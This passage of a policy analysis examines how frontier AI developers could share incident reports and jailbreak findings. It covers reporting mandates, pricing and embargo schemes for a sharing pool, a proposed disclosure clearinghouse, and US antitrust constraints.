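A developer that must report an incident to a government can still keep it from its rivals. California's officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before they forward a report, even to another part of government. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. These summaries will come too late to help a rival fix an urgent flaw, and they are unlikely to contain enough detail.

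EU reports could be more useful to rivals because, under the code, they should cover the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective actions. An authority could remove identifying details and send the technical lessons to other developers, as MITRE does for airlines. A law requiring this would remove much more of the developer's veto.

Compulsory sharing could also discourage developers from looking for problems. In an earlier example, a search with a 60% chance of finding a flaw cost 2 and was worth 2.4 to the developer. If the law made the developer share any flaw it found, and sharing cost it 1, the search would be worth only 1.8 and the developer would not run it. Paying the developer 1 for each finding would restore the incentive, so a law that compels sharing may still need payments.

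#### Getting developers to comply

A fine of $1 million is small for a frontier developer. A company that feared a shutdown like Fable 5's could lose far more by reporting an incident than by paying the fine, and it might expect never to be caught. California's penalty also applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's penalties are a stronger deterrent, since 3% of a €50 billion turnover is €1.5 billion.

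California makes incidents harder to hide by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits will check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

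Evidence from other industries suggests that mandates can work if legislators draft them carefully. Wei and Heim cite a study that found 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft, on average, where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

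Voluntary reporting can attract too few companies. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Because AI developers compete so strongly, Wei and Heim doubt they would be much keener to join.

But a reporting mandate that covers only serious harm misses most of the events engineers could learn from. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They also report that researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses, a protection that is easier to guarantee in a voluntary system.

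#### Could reporting duties discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to keep mandatory reporting separate from voluntary sharing. It recommends narrow, precise definitions of the incidents that companies must report, and would leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if officials expect a full analysis of the cause.

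Warnings shared through a pool could plausibly trigger a reporting duty. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a rival's warning might provide enough information. A developer might therefore prefer not to receive such warnings, and its rivals might hesitate to send them.

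This overlap is small now because a warning about a jailbreak that has harmed nobody doesn't describe a critical safety incident. The overlap would grow if legislators extended the duty to near misses. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow definitions. But Wei and Heim, independent researchers, also favour clear thresholds for mandatory reports and voluntary channels for the rest.

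Legislators could promise not to penalise a developer for what it learns from others in a pool. The promise should not cover the developer's own incidents, because the developer could then put an incident into the pool to escape the duty to report it.

### Sharing only some findings

Without outside money or compulsion, the pool has to leave some worthwhile findings unshared. The loss can be small. In the three-developer example, the best voluntary rule achieved 95% of the possible gain. But that rule was tailored to the exact distribution of gains, which the people running a real pool would not know. A cruder rule that needs less information may be more practical.

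One option is to share only critical findings. Suppose one finding in ten is critical. When a critical finding is shared, its holder loses between 0 and 1 and the recipient gains between 2 and 3. For other findings, the loss and the gain are each between 0 and 1. All values in each range are equally likely. A pool that sets a price of 1.5 for critical findings and leaves the rest unshared captures 57% of the possible net gain. Also offering a fixed price of 0.5 for the others raises this to 89%.

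The threshold alone therefore wastes a lot here, even though it catches every critical finding. A pool might still start with critical findings, because sharing them probably benefits the public most and the pool would have far fewer items to grade. It would need an independent grader, since a holder could withhold a critical finding by calling it routine.

The pool could also delay the release of a finding. Suppose a holder would lose between 0 and 4 by sharing immediately, and the recipient would gain between 2 and 4. A month later, the holder has fixed its own model and would lose at most 1.5, while the recipient's gain has fallen by a fifth, to between 1.6 and 3.2. Both would then benefit from sharing at a price of 1.55, so they always share.

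The developers' expected net gain is 1.65 this way, compared with 1.17 if they shared immediately whenever that was worthwhile. The delay leaves users of the recipient's model exposed for a month. But immediate sharing would be worthwhile only three-quarters of the time, and otherwise the recipient would never hear of the flaw. If the flaw would otherwise last more than four months, the delay reduces the average time that users are exposed. An embargo would be much harder to justify for an attack that criminals already use.

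### A clearinghouse for outsiders' findings

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that users and outside researchers find in released models. It would vet submitters and grade the severity of each jailbreak against a common standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give developers a reasonable period to fix the flaw, after which the researcher could publish and collect a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse could also host shared data for training safeguards.

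They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Under its system, no single company can suppress a report indefinitely.

Unlike a developer, a researcher has no customers to lose when another company's model becomes safer, so the bounty doesn't need to compensate for a competitive loss. It mainly has to cover the researcher's time and be more attractive than alternatives such as publishing the jailbreak on social media or selling it on a black market.

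Outside researchers also weaken a developer's veto over sharing its own findings. Suppose a secret jailbreak is worth $0.5 million a month to its holder until rivals learn about it. If outsiders have a 10% chance each month of finding and reporting the same flaw, the secret lasts ten months on average and is worth $5 million. If the chance is 50%, it lasts two months and is worth $1 million. The rivals' gain from buying the finding also shrinks, because they would soon learn of it anyway. The two sides may therefore find it no easier to agree on a price, but less is lost if they fail.

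The clearinghouse would have a free-rider problem of its own, because it would notify every affected developer, including any that didn't contribute to the bounties. The sums may be too small for this to matter much. A hundred bounties of $50,000 would cost $5 million a year, or $1 million each for five developers. If one stopped contributing, the others would pay $1.25 million each.

Developers may care more about controlling how severe their flaws appear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long each developer took to fix them. This would put pressure on slow developers but also give them a reason not to join. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution altogether, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to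 defences that can block a whole class of jailbreaks at once.

Some of the infrastructure already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to the CERT Coordination Center. It can deliver a report to several developers but can't make them act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

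The clearinghouse would collect reports from outside the companies, so it would also miss developers' failed attacks, internal test results and incident records unless developers chose to share them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore also ask developers to use the Forum's agreement more and to publish how much they use it.

#### An AI information-sharing centre

The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) that the White House ordered in 2025 could handle some of this information. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the centre, and its members would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. That would suit warnings about hostile users and attacks in progress, which are relatively easy to share. The centre may be less suitable for developers to exchange working jailbreaks, because it would also serve banks, hospitals and power companies,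 and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

*AI Security Priorities* calls for broader, trusted systems through which developers, other industries and government can share threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. The experts ranked this sixth for cost-effectiveness. A centre of this kind would make sharing cheaper and safer, but its members would still decide what to share.

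### Would antitrust law allow payments and exclusion?

Most legal analysis so far has considered developers that share safety information for free. A pool that paid for findings, or withheld them from outsiders, would raise harder legal questions.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Felstead, courts usually treat price fixing and market division as illegal in themselves, but assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. In a longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead expects most safety collaborations to survive that test.

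#### Payments

A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a price for findings if the payments were necessary for sharing, because developers would not be agreeing on what customers pay for AI models. A common schedule of bounties for outside researchers would need more care, because rival buyers would be agreeing on what to pay their suppliers, which can also count as price fixing. It would be safer for an independent clearinghouse to set the bounties.

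How developers pay each other also affects customers. Consider the market model with a substitutability s of 0.8, in which sharing lowered the follower's cost from 0.5 to the leader's 0.3. Suppose each developer pays the other a royalty of 0.156 on every unit it sells instead of a flat payment. The royalties largely cancel out, but they raise the cost of each sale, so both developers sell less. Each one's profit is 9% higher than if they shared for free. The price is 0.65 instead of 0.55, and consumer surplus is 19% lower than before they shared anything. A pool that makes models safer could therefore leave customers worse off than no pool. Flat payments for each finding avoid this because they don't depend on how much a developer sells.

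#### Reports about losses and gains

Some mechanisms ask each developer to report how much it would gain or lose from a finding. An honest answer can reveal sales forecasts, profit margins or launch plans. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that sharing such information can help competitors coordinate even without an agreement, and that a rival with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer the same information.

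A neutral operator could reduce the antitrust risk by collecting the reports and telling members only what they would receive and pay. A fixed price would reduce it further, because developers would only have to accept or refuse it. This is another reason for a pool to prefer a simple rule to one that is more efficient in theory.

#### Exclusion

A threat to exclude outsiders can persuade developers to join, but it can also weaken a competitor. In 1945, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news-sharing pool owned by newspapers, over by-laws that let members keep their own competitors out. In 1985, the court was more lenient towards a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, but it indicated that exclusion could still be illegal in itself if a cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

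A pool of the leading AI developers might well have that kind of power. Its legal position would be stronger if it admitted any developer that met published security standards and paid a fee based on the pool's costs. The founders would then lose some of the advantage of a small pool, and that advantage is much of what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

#### Reducing the legal risk

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some antitrust protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it lets participants that notify the government limit any damages to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that the Act would probably cover joint red-teaming protocols and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But the Act doesn't protect exchanges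 of information about costs, sales, profits or prices unless the project reasonably requires them, which is another reason to avoid elaborate reports.

Antitrust agencies could also issue guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included safe harbours. Those would have been little help to frontier developers, since one of them generally required participants to hold no more than 20% of the market between them. Developers can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan, but it may decline to state its enforcement intentions. A favourable answer describes only its current intentions and does not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

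Felstead sees merit in a new antitrust exemption modelled on the 2015 law that protects companies sharing cyber threat information. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would let developers exchange information and assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate frontier model risks. The Institute also proposes letting the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. This safeguard matters because a few companies dominate frontier AI, and Felstead does not want them to escape antitrust scrutiny altogether. The draft's main clause does not mention charging for the information or withholding it from competitors, so a pool that did either might still have to defend itself under the ordinary antitrust rules.
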